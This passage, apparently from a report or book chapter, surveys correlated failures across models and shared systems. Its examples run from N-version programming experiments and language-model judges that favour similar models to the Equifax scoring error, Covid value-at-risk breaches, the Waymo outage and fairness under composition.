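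Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) is the best-known test of independence. It used 27 students at two American universities, who each wrote the same program without discussing it with the others. The program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 random test cases, a different set for each student, before it was accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran the accepted versions on the same million cases and compared their outputs with those of a heavily tested reference program.

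Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of cases. Given their failure rates, if the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 126 cases. Two or more actually failed together on 1,255, and on two of those cases eight programs failed at once. The common faults involved programs from both universities, so a shared university does not explain them.

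Some of the students made the same mistakes. The program had to decide whether three points lay on a straight line, which is true if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the second possibility. One program failed 231 times for this reason. Another failed 37 times, always on cases where the first failed too. But a shared mistake didn't always cause shared failures. Four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers at limited precision, yet this caused only eight cases where more than one program failed.

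About half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of the problem may be harder for everyone, which is Eckhardt and Lee's explanation. They also suggested that testing may remove the unusual faults and leave the common ones. If so, validation makes models more accurate but also makes their remaining errors more alike. The experiment could not distinguish between these explanations.

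The experiment also involved only one small problem, and most of the students had little professional experience. Some supporters of N-version programming criticised the work, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. It tried 69 combinations of agent, language model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 test cases. On a million further cases, two or more programs failed together 429 times, against 115 expected.

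Changing the programming language did little to make the programs fail on different inputs. In 146 pairs of programs written in different languages, both programs failed at least once, and in 81 of these pairs they failed on exactly the same inputs. The most common fault was in finding the smallest circle that contains three points. Many programs used the circle that passes through all three, which is too large when the points form an obtuse triangle. Ron and colleagues concluded that changing the agent, model or language did not count as using a different method in Littlewood and Miller's sense.

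Voting still helped, cutting the average number of failures from 387 to 131 across all 17,296 possible groups of three programs. Much of that gain came from outvoting one very poor program, whose 10,469 failures were more than half of all individual failures. No group of three failed more than 419 times. But voting could not fix the circle mistake when two of the three programs made it, because they outvoted the third.

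### Language models that give the same wrong answer

A bank might buy language models from three suppliers and expect them to make different mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this expectation using two public collections of answers to multiple-choice questions, one from the AI platform Hugging Face (349 models and 12,032 questions) and one from Stanford's Helm project (71 models and 14,042 questions). They also had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés suited 30 job descriptions.

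The measure for the multiple-choice questions was how often each pair of models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Unlike the joint failure rate, it does not measure how often both are wrong. It matters most when people treat agreement between models as a sign that an answer is right.

| | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Same wrong answer, average over pairs | 42% | 60% |
| Same wrong answer if models chose among wrong answers at random | 13% | 33% |

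Kim and colleagues then looked for what predicts agreement. On Hugging Face, agreement was about 7 percentage points higher for models from the same company and 8 points higher for models with the same base architecture. On Helm, sharing a company added only 2 points, and accuracy mattered much more. Their regression predicts 60% agreement for two models of average accuracy from different companies, and 74% if both are one standard deviation above average. A company that replaces two mediocre models with two excellent ones therefore gets fewer errors, but the new models are more likely to agree when both are wrong.

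Models from different suppliers may not differ much either. On Helm, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models.

In a hiring simulation, employers ranked applicants using language models' résumé ratings, and each employer interviewed the top quarter. If 20 employers ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview (0.75²⁰). When the employers used different models, about 20% got none. If they all used the same model for the same job, 75% would get none. Some of the applicants in that 20% may have been unsuitable, so the figure does not measure error.

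The results changed when each employer could hire only one person and applicants could choose among offers. Applicants who found jobs got employers they liked better, on average, when every employer used the same model. The applicants that model favoured could pick from many offers, and the employers they turned down hired someone else. Applying widely also made less difference. When employers ranked applicants at random, those who applied to 30 employers were about seven times as likely to find a job as those who applied to one, but they were only about twice as likely when all employers used the same model.

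Among the arrangements that used language models, employers did worst with a single randomly chosen model, because the best applicants were less likely to be hired. Employers did best with the latest models from five companies. Those models were more alike than a random selection but also more accurate, and in this market accuracy helped employers more than diversity did.

### Models that check other models

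Correlated errors are a particular problem when one model grades another's answers. A judge model without an answer key has to rely on its own answer, so it accepts a wrong answer if it would have made the same mistake and marks down a correct one if it gets the question wrong itself. In Kim and colleagues' data, judges overestimated the accuracy of models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underestimated the accuracy of more accurate ones.

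In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured this bias with nine judges and 39 models. Each model answered 8,707 questions twice, once as multiple choice and once in its own words. The researchers used the multiple-choice answers to measure how similar each model was to each judge, and had the judges mark the free-form answers. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked a small model from its own family as 71% correct and Llama-3.1-70B as 67% correct. On multiple choice, the small model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

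All nine judges gave higher marks to models that were more similar to them. Some of the higher marks were deserved, because accurate models tend to resemble accurate judges. But after the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and marks was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. Choosing a judge from a different company is therefore not enough to make the marking independent.

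Goel and colleagues also sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. The more accurate models' mistakes were more alike. Most of the models in this study and in Kim and colleagues' are now at least two years old, so the exact figures may not hold for current ones.

Models' errors can also be correlated on tasks other than multiple-choice questions, such as forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 yes-or-no questions whose outcomes were already known. Each error was the forecast minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, and 0.78 without the questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training.

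Much of that figure could come from the way Spiro defined an error, so it may be weaker evidence of shared thinking than it seems. Both models' errors include the same outcome, so the errors move together even if the forecasts are unrelated. Suppose half the questions resolve as yes, and two forecasters give unrelated and uninformative probabilities with a standard deviation of 0.25. Their errors would have a correlation of 0.8. The models in the study did better than uninformative forecasters, so the calculation doesn't reproduce their situation, but it does show that the figure shouldn't be compared with zero.

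Spiro found that all three models overestimated the chance of a yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. The average of their forecasts would still be about 11 points too high. Spiro found no sign that this bias had spread to human forecasters on the same website, but the test was too small to rule out a modest effect.

### How much agreement is too much?

Every claim that models agree "too much" needs a baseline for how much they should agree. A common one depends only on accuracy. Two independent models that are each right 95% of the time would agree in being right or wrong on 90.5% of cases (0.95² + 0.05²). The error-consistency score from *Beyond accuracy*, which Goel and colleagues refined for their own measure, expresses how far the observed agreement exceeds this:

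score = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

In the example with easy and hard cases, the models agree on 93.4% of cases, so they score 0.30 on a scale where independent models score 0 and models that always agree score 1. The whole score comes from uneven difficulty, because the models are independent on each case, even though 0.30 looks like substantial dependence.

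Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, raise this objection against both earlier studies. (Nikhil Garg is an author of Kim and colleagues' paper too.) They reanalysed the Hugging Face and Helm answers with item response theory, which exam designers use to separate the ability of a student from the difficulty of a question. In this theory, the probability that model j is right on question i is

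Φ(aᵢ × θⱼ + bᵢ),

where θⱼ is the model's ability, bᵢ is how easy the question is, aᵢ is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones, and Φ is the same function as in the Basel formula. When Jo and colleagues left out the differences in easiness, they found strong correlations, as the earlier studies had. When they included them, the correlations shrank, and some went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

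This does not prove that the models are independent, because the researchers had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. If every model in the sample shares a blind spot, the questions it affects look hard. Jo and colleagues showed this with 57 models that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Forty were random forests, which combine many decision trees and tend to make similar errors. The random forests seemed uncorrelated when analysed alone. Their correlation became visible as the researchers added other types of model, which got some of the forests' "hard" cases right. OpenAI's models on Helm showed the same pattern.

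Jo and colleagues also proved that a sufficiently flexible baseline can account for any pattern of agreement between models. An analyst can always invent enough hidden properties of the cases to make the models independent once those properties are known. Choosing a baseline therefore means judging which causes of agreement count as normal. Jo and colleagues recommend choosing the baseline in advance, justifying the choice and checking whether other reasonable baselines lead to the same conclusion.

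Some evidence of dependence survives this objection. In the Hugging Face data, the models fell into two clusters that matched their origins, such as their contributors and model families, but not their overall accuracy or their strengths in different subjects. Jo and colleagues concluded that these models share errors for reasons other than difficulty. For Helm, they could not tell whether the models were independent or whether they were all so similar that the test could not work.

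The joint failure rate is also still valid, because it is counted directly, without a baseline. If the lender's two models both miss the same 169 frauds, the lender loses money on those frauds whether the cause is difficulty or shared training. Likewise, a judge overrates a model that shares its mistakes, whatever the reason they share them. Knight and Leveson's result is still a reason for caution about voting, even if uneven difficulty explains all of it.

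The claim that better models are becoming more alike is less certain. Suppose an older generation of models fails on 30% of easy cases and 60% of hard ones, and a newer generation fails on 1% and 41%. If one case in ten is hard, the similarity score rises from 0.04 to 0.30, even though models in both generations fail independently of one another on each case. The score rises because the newer models rarely fail on easy cases, so most of their remaining errors fall on the hard ones. Goel and colleagues checked for difficulty and found only slightly more similarity on harder questions, so they doubted that difficulty explained their trend. Jo and colleagues' reanalysis makes that conclusion harder to accept without testing other baselines.

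How a lender should respond depends on why its models miss the same frauds. If some frauds are hard for every model that sees only the application form, a second supplier's model will miss them too, and the lender needs new information. If they are hard only for one family of models, a model from another family would help. The lender can find out which is true by running a candidate model on the frauds its current models missed.

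### What one dataset can guarantee

Developers could try to train models that rarely fail together instead of measuring correlation afterwards. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) studied how far this is possible when all the models must be trained on one dataset. They considered yes-or-no predictions and required each of k models to be accurate on its own. The models' joint error on a case is the probability that all k get it wrong.

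The simplest approach is to train each model on its own independent dataset. If a model trained on a random dataset gets case x wrong with probability q, then k models trained on independent datasets all get it wrong with probability qᵏ. At q = 5%, three models are all wrong on that case with probability 0.0125%, but this approach takes k times as much data.

In some problems, models can be kept from failing together only by using more data. Suppose one creditworthy applicant in 1,000 belongs to a group with an unusual kind of income, and ten lenders train their models on the same 1,000 past customers. There is a 37% chance that the data contain nobody from the group (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). If so, all ten models may reject its members, since nothing in the data distinguishes them from applicants who default. Training more models on the same data doesn't help. To cut the chance of missing the group to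 1%, the lenders need about 4,600 customers, and to cut it to 0.1% they need about 6,900. Cohen and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, reducing the joint error on a case to γ requires increasing the size of the dataset by a factor of at least order log(1/γ).

Other errors come from chance choices during training, such as the random numbers that a learning method starts from. These are easier to deal with, because developers can train again on the same data with new random numbers. Cohen and colleagues proved that this works if the method is replicable, meaning that two different random datasets usually lead to the same prediction on a case when the random numbers are the same. Let ρ be the largest probability that the two predictions differ. For a case with q below one half, the joint error of k models is at most

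(2q + √ρ)ᵏ

for a share of at least 1 − √ρ of possible datasets. With q at 5% and ρ at 1%, the limit is 4% for two models and 0.8% for three, and it holds for at least 90% of datasets.

A method with such consistent results can still produce varied models. If the data hardly affect the prediction, the random numbers must cause most of the errors, so a model trained with new random numbers may be right where another is wrong. The method needs a lot of data, because the amount required grows at least roughly as 1/ρ². Cohen and colleagues recommend splitting the data among the models instead, unless developers want replicability for some other reason.

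Splitting the training data between two models can reduce the errors they share, even when it makes each model less accurate. Cohen and colleagues drew on an earlier theorem about problems in which some available rule classifies every case correctly. Developers could train one model on all the data and use it twice, or train two models on half the data each. The guaranteed limit on how often the two half-data models are wrong together is lower, by a logarithmic factor, than the best general limit on the single model's error. A bank that needs one good score should still train on all its data, but a bank that uses a second model as a backup may do better by reserving some data for it.

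Even fully separate data would not bring the lender's shared misses down to 25, because the rate qᵏ applies to one case at a time and q differs from case to case, just as d does in Eckhardt and Lee's formula. If q is 1% for the 90% of frauds that are easy and 41% for the 10% that are hard, two models trained on separate data still both miss 1.69% of frauds. To go lower, the lender has to make the hard frauds easier to detect or find a second method that tends to miss different ones.

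## Shared data, vendors and services

Accurate models can also fail together on easy cases if a fault outside the models affects all of them. Suppose the lender's fraud, credit-scoring and credit-limit models all use data from the same credit bureau, a company that collects people's borrowing records and sells them to lenders. If the bureau sends wrong data about a customer, all three models can be wrong, and none can correct the others.

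Engineers call this a common-cause failure. The International Atomic Energy Agency defines such events as "multiple failures of components from shared root causes". ReliaSoft's *The Beta Factor Method* lists vibration, miscalibration and improper maintenance as typical causes in machinery. The nuclear industry has studied the problem since the 1970s because a shared cause can cancel the benefit of having backups, as Rausand and Lundteigen explain in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*. The shutdown of both guidance computers on Ariane 5 was a common-cause failure.

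### The beta-factor model

The simplest way to calculate the effect is the beta-factor model. Let Q be the probability that one component fails, and β the share of that probability that comes from a cause common to all the components. Each component then fails on its own with probability (1 − β)Q, and the common cause strikes with probability βQ. PTC's *Beta Factor Model* states the main assumption, which is that the common cause always disables every component. For n components,

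P(all fail) ≈ βQ + [(1 − β)Q]ⁿ.

Suppose the lender screens payments with several fraud checks, any one of which is enough, and each check is down 1% of the time. The table gives the chance that all of them are down at once.

| Number of checks | No common cause (β = 0) | β = 1% | β = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 1,700 |
| 3 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 9,900 | 1 in 2,000 |
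| 10 | 1 in 100 billion billion | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 2,000 |

With three checks and β at 5%, 95% of each check's outages are unrelated to the others, yet the lender loses all three checks 500 times as often as it would if every outage were independent. Adding seven more checks hardly helps, because the common cause disables those too, but halving β would halve the joint failure rate. Nagaraj and Lee make the same point about AI agents that share one language model.

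Each check's approval may have accounted for its 1% outage rate, but a log of one check's outages doesn't show whether the other checks were down at the same time. Three separately approved checks can therefore look independent even though they all depend on one database. Estimating β requires records of joint failures, which are scarce for software. The IAEA reserves common-cause events for dependencies that engineers have not modeled explicitly. If the lender knows that its checks share a database, it should include the database's outage rate in the calculation and use β for the shared causes it has not modeled.

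### Wrong data from one supplier

Equifax, one of the three largest US credit bureaus, sent lenders wrong credit scores for about three weeks in 2022. Its Online Model Server turned each person's credit file into attributes, such as whether the person had ever been 60 days late on a credit card, and then ran scoring models on them. According to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Consent Order* (2025), a code change on 17 March made the server calculate some attributes from a fixed date instead of the current one. The affected attributes included the age of a person's oldest account and the number of credit inquiries in the past month, according to an industry source cited in National Mortgage Professional's *Equifax Telling Lenders Of Potential Errors In Credit Scores* (2022).

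Scoring models such as FICO's then worked as designed, but on incorrect attributes. Equifax also sold some of the attributes, so scores that other companies calculated from them may have been wrong too. *Equifax Coding Error* (2022), a notice from the large US mortgage buyer Fannie Mae, reported that the error may have affected about 12% of scores. Any lender that received Equifax data online in that period, directly or through a reseller, could have been affected.

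Most of the changes were small. Equifax reportedly told resellers that fewer than 1% of mortgage scores changed by more than 20 points. But the CFPB found that the error affected so many people that over 600,000 received scores at least 10 points too low, including 139,000 whose scores were at least 25 points too low. Thousands may have been offered worse credit terms. In August 2022, Equifax said that scores had shifted by 25 points or more for fewer than 300,000 people, a count that may include increases (Equifax, 2022).

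A lender's validation would have checked that Equifax scores separated good accounts from bad ones in past data. Correctly calculated scores still did this, but a fault arose later on a supplier's server. The lender's monitoring could easily have missed the error too. Suppose a lender sorts applicants into ten equal score bands, and the error moves 4% of the people in each band except the lowest into the band below. Only the top and bottom bands change size, because the other eight gain as many people as they lose. The population stability index is about 0.0003, and many teams investigate only when it exceeds 0.1. Checking the underlying credit reports wouldn't have revealed the error either, because it did not change them.

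An ordinary test at Equifax could have caught the error. Before releasing the new code, staff could have scored a stored set of credit files with the old and new versions and compared the results. They would have needed to repeat this with the system clock set to several dates, because a fixed date in the code does no harm on the day it matches. The CFPB described the cause as "test code" in a live system. Equifax agreed in a settlement with Pennsylvania to review and test any change likely to lower credit scores before putting it into use (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Assurance of Voluntary Compliance*, 2024).

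Equifax began investigating on 22 March and finished correcting the problem on 8 April, but lenders first heard about it around 20 May, according to National Mortgage Professional's source. By then they had been lending on the wrong scores and did not know which decisions to revisit. In June, Fannie Mae wrote to remind each lender that it was responsible for the accuracy of its credit data, although none of them controlled the faulty system.

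It is uncertain how much harm the error did. Fannie Mae later decided that the errors were not material under its own rules for buying loans, according to Orrick's *Fannie and Freddie release updated guidance on credit score coding glitch* (2022). That decision concerned mortgages, but credit scores also affect car loans and insurance. Dozens of lenders and insurers compensated customers and recovered the cost from Equifax, according to Hudson Valley Press' *AG Letitia James Secures $725,000 From Equifax*. The CFPB's 2025 order included a $15 million penalty, which also covered years of mishandled consumer disputes, according to the agency's case summary, *Equifax Inc. and Equifax Information Services LLC*. Equifax neither admitted nor denied the findings.

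The common source can also be inside a bank. Litvinova and Dighe (2018), in *How to reduce a domino effect*, mapped the connections between the models that the bank State Street used for the Federal Reserve's annual stress test. The upstream model with the widest influence generated economic scenarios and supplied inputs to most of the others. They warned that a model that looks low-risk when validated alone may still affect many models downstream without its owner knowing.

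### A shock that no model had seen

The Covid pandemic affected many banks' models at once without any coding error. The clearest figures are for value-at-risk models, which estimate how much a bank's trading portfolio could lose in a day. Losses should exceed this estimate on only about 1% of days, and each such day is called an exception. In the first quarter of 2020, nine of the most important US banks should have had about six exceptions between them. Abboud, Anderson and colleagues (2021), in *Banks' Backtesting Exceptions during the COVID-19 Crash*, counted 57, an average of 6.3 per bank.

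US capital rules treated exceptions as a sign of a poor model. A bank with up to four exceptions in 250 trading days multiplied its value-at-risk figures by 3 when calculating its capital requirement. The multiplier rose to 3.5 for six exceptions and 4 for ten or more. The exceptions would have raised the banks' requirements by $3.3 billion during a market crash. Regulators first froze the multipliers and then excluded all exceptions between 6 and 27 March.

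Abboud and colleagues ran several standard models on a simple portfolio of shares, US government bonds and corporate bonds to find out whether the models were to blame. Historical simulation assumes that tomorrow's changes will resemble those of the past year. GARCH models give extra weight to the latest market movements, so they react faster when volatility rises.

| Model | Exceptions, first quarter of 2020 |
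|---|---|
| Historical simulation | 9 |
| GARCH, settings updated daily | 6 |
| GARCH, settings from 2019 | 9 |
| GARCH, settings from 2019 and data a week old | 11 |
| The nine banks' own models, on their own portfolios | 6.3 on average |

Even the best of these models had six exceptions, so switching models would not have solved the banks' problem. Earlier back-tests could not have revealed it, because markets had not moved this way in the test period. Extending the tests back to the 2008 financial crisis would have helped only partly. The VIX, an index of expected volatility in US shares, rose by 24.9 points on 12 March 2020, whereas it rose by more than 7 points on only 1% of days during the 2008 crisis.

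Abboud and colleagues, who had access to confidential supervisory data, concluded that market conditions were mainly responsible. But *Evaluating Banks’ Value-at-Risk Models during the COVID-19 Crisis* (2023), a study of individual trading desks, found that exceptions in the previous ten days helped to predict new ones, especially during the crisis. If a model adjusts fully to new conditions, recent exceptions should not help to predict new ones, so the banks' models were probably adjusting too slowly. The table is consistent with both findings, since daily updating reduced the exceptions, but only from nine to six. A bank could have discovered slow updating beforehand by replaying the 2008 crisis with its usual data delays, but no back-test on past data could have reproduced March 2020.

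The regulators' decision makes sense as a judgement on each model, because a shock that makes every model fail does little to show which ones are badly built. But it also removed from each bank's record the days on which the models failed together. On those days, the portfolios that the nine banks had held at the previous day's close lost a total of $6.3 billion. The banks more than recovered these losses by trading during the day, but capital rules cannot rely on that happening in the next crisis.

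Credit models had a different problem. *Covid chaos spurs on search for model risk aggregation* describes the economic shutdown and unprecedented government support of 2020 and the sudden recovery of 2021, all of which fell outside most models' assumptions. A model trained on earlier recessions, when job losses led to missed payments, could forecast too many defaults while support payments were helping borrowers keep up with their loans. If a team then refitted the model to 2020 data, the model would have suited conditions that were about to end.

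In a Bank of England survey in August 2020, about 35% of banks said the pandemic had worsened their machine-learning models' performance. That is about 11 banks, based on the sample of 32 reported in Central Banking's *Covid-19 highlighted machine learning model limits*. The survey recorded only whether the effect was small or large, so it doesn't show how much accuracy the banks lost. *The impact of Covid on machine learning and data science* (Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew, 2020) attributed the decline to changes in the data and in the relationships the models had learned. The population stability index cannot detect that similar applicants have started to default at a different rate, so a lender has to wait for outcomes to find out.

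The Bank of England's *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models* called for more continuous monitoring and validation than static tests provide. This would shorten the time a lender relies on a failing model, but the lender would still have no working replacement if the same shock had also invalidated the backup.

### Too many requests at once

A shared service can work for each user separately but fail when all of them need it at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off traffic lights across the city. According to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025), 130,000 customers had no electricity at one point, and Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the middle of streets with their hazard lights flashing.

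Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask for confirmation before crossing. On the day of the outage, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog. Some cars waited too long for an answer and added to the congestion, and Waymo eventually suspended the service.

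Waymo did not publish the number of requests or the waiting times, so the figures in this example are invented. Suppose a support team can answer 60 requests a minute and normally receives 15. If an outage raises the number received to 90 a minute, the backlog grows by 30 a minute. After 20 minutes, 600 requests are waiting and a new one takes 10 minutes to reach the front. A car that requests help in an intersection then obstructs traffic while it waits, even though the team is still answering 60 requests a minute.

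Testing one car at one dark traffic signal would have shown that it stops, requests confirmation if necessary and proceeds safely, but not how long confirmation takes when hundreds of other cars are requesting it too. Waymo had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution in its early deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages. Those outages gave little warning of long delays because a queue can stay short until requests exceed capacity and then grow without limit.

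An ordinary capacity test would probably have been enough here. Waymo could have estimated how many cars would encounter dark traffic signals in a citywide power cut, multiplied this by how often each car asks for confirmation, and compared the result with how many requests its staff could answer. This test requires no new theory of interacting models, but somebody has to run it for the whole fleet. Philip Koopman, an autonomous vehicle expert at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should now require proof that the cars could cope with an earthquake.

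Answering requests faster may not be enough. According to a post from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some of the stranded robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have to move particular cars first. They can't plan that order if the system treats each car as independent. Waymo responded to the outage by giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they would cross dark signals more decisively. This reduces requests for confirmation, but it also removes some of the human checks that the company had originally thought necessary. The company attributed the gridlock mainly to the disabled traffic lights and didn't specify in its account how much of the delay its cars caused.

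### Many applications on one foundation model

Businesses increasingly build applications on a foundation model, a large AI model that a supplier trains once and offers to many customers. Suppose the lender uses the same language model to read payslips, summarise fraud investigations, answer customers and draft collections letters, and validates each application separately. If the supplier then replaces the model behind its service, all four applications change on the same day, although nobody at the lender has changed them.

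The new model might write better letters but start misreading weekly pay as monthly pay, and the lender could not detect this from the original approvals. If the lender can test the new model before it goes live, running it on a stored set of payslips with known answers would reveal the error in an afternoon.

If an update affects 40 applications and a validation team can retest one a week, retesting them all will take about nine months. Like Waymo's support staff, the team has enough capacity for normal demand but not for requests that all arrive together. Staying on a frozen version postpones this work only until the supplier withdraws that version.

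A second vendor may not provide a real backup either. Two companies can sell different fraud tools that query the same foundation model or run different models on the same cloud service. In the beta-factor formula, an outage at the shared supplier belongs in the βQ term, which adding a third tool built on the same service would not reduce.

The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial authorities internationally, examined this concentration in *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025). The report divides the supply chain for generative AI into chips, cloud computing, training data, pre-trained models and user applications. It found that the market for specialised chips was the most concentrated, and that cloud computing was significantly concentrated among a few global companies. Many financial institutions cannot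 afford to build a model comparable to a supplier's, so they can either use a supplier's model or do without generative AI. Some suppliers provide both the model and the cloud service it runs on, so a customer that wants to leave may have to replace both.

The danger depends on what institutions use the models for. In October 2025, the Financial Stability Board judged that institutions were adopting generative AI cautiously and apparently making limited use of it in critical functions. Their use of it may have grown since then, and supervisors would not necessarily know. The board's survey of its members received 28 responses, from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. Many respondents asked firms about AI from outside suppliers, but only a few asked how critical the applications were.

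There is less evidence about actual disruptions. The board cites a 2024 working paper that linked ChatGPT outages to changes in trading volume, price volatility and the gap between buying and selling prices. Those results suggest that many investors were relying on the same service, but they do not show that an outage or update has made several banks' approved applications fail together.

Using fewer suppliers also has advantages. A large supplier may have better security and more reliable systems than a small bank could build, and the board warns that too many suppliers can make a bank's systems hard to manage. A bank can also download an open-weight model and run it on its own computers. The bank can then decide when to update the model and keep working if the supplier's service goes down, but banks that download the same model still share its faults.

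## Several models acting on the same customer

Models that share no supplier, data or blind spot can still jointly harm a customer, because their decisions all affect the same person. Suppose the lender runs ten automated checks for things like new devices, changes of address and unusual payments, and each wrongly flags 2% of good customers in a year. If the errors are independent, about 18% of good customers get at least one false flag that year (1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.183), although each check's validation report shows only 2%.

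Overlapping errors affect fewer customers, but affect some of them repeatedly. Suppose one good customer in ten has an unusual pattern, such as irregular income or frequent moves. Each check wrongly flags 11% of these customers and 1% of the rest, so the average is still 2%.

| Good customers with | Independent errors | Errors concentrated on the unusual tenth |
|---|---|---|
| At least one false flag | 18.3% | 15.5% |
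| Two or more false flags | 1.6% | 3.4% |

In the second case, nearly nine in ten of the customers with two or more false flags come from the unusual tenth. If errors are independent, each check could wrongly flag only 0.2% of good customers to keep the share with any false flag at 2%. A check that flags so few people would normally miss more fraud. The lender therefore has to decide how many false flags a customer should face in total, which it can't do while approving one check at a time.

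### Changes that help alone and harm together

The lender's models can also lead to conflicting actions. The marketing model may select a customer for a new card because she has been borrowing more, while the collections model puts her on a call list because she has missed a payment. Both predictions may be right, since she may be likely both to accept the offer and to pay if someone calls.

A model can change the risk another model has measured. Suppose the credit-scoring model estimates that a customer with a $2,000 limit has a 4% chance of default. The credit-limit model classes this risk as low and raises the limit to $8,000. If the customer borrows the extra money, the monthly payments rise and the 4% estimate no longer applies. The score was correct for customers at their existing limits, and a back-test on those customers cannot show how they would have coped with four times as much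 credit.

Lenders can test a new model by applying it to a random group of customers and comparing them with the rest. But a model's effect may depend on which others are live. In this invented example, a new credit-limit model gives reliable customers more credit, and a new marketing model sells the same customers a second card. The table shows yearly profit per customer.

| | Old marketing model | New marketing model |
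|---|---|---|
| Old credit-limit model | $100 | $105 |
| New credit-limit model | $108 | $92 |

Either change alone increases profit because customers pay more interest. Together, the changes leave some customers with more debt than they can repay. Two teams that tested their models separately would expect a combined gain of $13, but launching both loses $8.

Running the two experiments at the same time may not reveal the problem. If each team tries its new model on a random 10% of customers, only 1% get both. The credit-limit team measures a gain of $5.90 (0.9 × 8 − 0.1 × 13), the marketing team measures a gain of $2.90 (0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 16), and both launch. If each team instead used half the customers, they would measure losses of $2.50 and $5.50. Both would probably drop their models, although either one alone would increase profit.

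To find the $92, the lender has to look separately at the customers who got both changes. Two 10% trials on 100,000 customers give about 1,000 such customers, which may be too few to measure a change in an outcome as rare as default. Keeping one group of customers out of all the changes would at least show whether the changes are losing money overall.

### Fair models in an unfair system

The lender could avoid conflicting messages by contacting each customer about only one thing at a time, with a rule for which model goes first. But such a rule can make the system unfair even if every model is fair, as *Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) showed for online advertising.

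They used a definition called individual fairness, which requires similar people to have similar chances. What counts as similar depends on the task. For a job advertisement, it might mean being similarly qualified. If D(u, v) is the distance between two people for that task, and p(u) and p(v) are their chances of seeing the advertisement, the rule is

|p(u) − p(v)| ≤ D(u, v).

In one hypothetical example, a job advertiser and a home-goods advertiser compete for one space on a web page. Two people are equally qualified for the job, but one is a new parent and more likely to buy home goods. If both advertisers bid, the home-goods advertiser wins.

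| | New parent | Other person |
|---|---|---|
| Home-goods advertiser bids | 70% | 10% |
| Job advertiser bids | 80% | 80% |
| Person sees the job advertisement | 24% | 72% |

The job advertiser treats the two people identically, and the home-goods advertiser has a legitimate reason to treat them differently. But the new parent sees the job advertisement only when the home-goods advertiser does not bid, so the chance of seeing it is 30% × 80%, or 24%. Changing the rule for settling clashes cannot guarantee fairness. Dwork and Ilvento proved that for any such rule, and any two tasks with nontrivial distance measures, some pair of separately fair models becomes unfair in combination. They expect the problem to be common in practice, though the proof doesn't show that it affects every pair.

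Checking results by group can miss this problem. Suppose the job advertiser notices that its ad reaches too few women and bids more for all of them. It may win more women without children while still losing mothers to the home-goods advertiser. The ad then reaches equal numbers of men and women, but mothers still rarely see it. The job advertiser may not know who is a parent, and the law may forbid it to collect that data.

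As a remedy, Dwork and Ilvento propose picking one advertiser at random before anyone bids and running only that advertiser's model. If each advertiser is equally likely to be picked, each person in the example has a 40% chance of seeing the job advertisement. Neither advertiser has to change its model. But the advertising space is empty more often. The new parent's chance of seeing any advertisement falls from 94% to 75%, and the other person's falls from 82% to 45%.

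Several institutions that make the same kind of decision can also be fair separately but unfair together. Suppose two students apply to five colleges, and each college independently accepts one with probability 20% and the other with probability 10%. If their qualifications justify a gap of 10 percentage points, each college is fair. But their chances of getting into at least one college are 67% and 41%, a gap of 26 points. Dwork and Ilvento found that adding another fair college to a fair system keeps the system fair if each student has at least a 50% chance of getting into one or more of the existing colleges and at least a 50% chance of getting into the new one.

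### Why a better shared algorithm can lead to worse hiring

The colleges in that example judge students independently. In an algorithmic monoculture, many decision-makers rely on the same model or very similar ones. People often worry that a shock could make the shared model fail everywhere. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that a monoculture can also lead to worse decisions in normal conditions, even if the shared algorithm is more accurate than each firm's own method.

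In the main model, two firms each hire one person. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use an algorithm that gives both firms the same, more accurate ranking. The firms choose in a random order, and each hires the highest-ranked candidate still available. Total welfare here means the combined quality of the people hired, not how well the applicants fare.

Their result can be worked out for three candidates worth 10, 5 and 0 to a firm. Suppose each firm's own ranking puts the best candidate first 57% of the time and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. The rankings follow the Mallows model, in which a ranking becomes less likely with each pair of candidates it puts in the wrong order. The table shows the average value of the person a firm hires.

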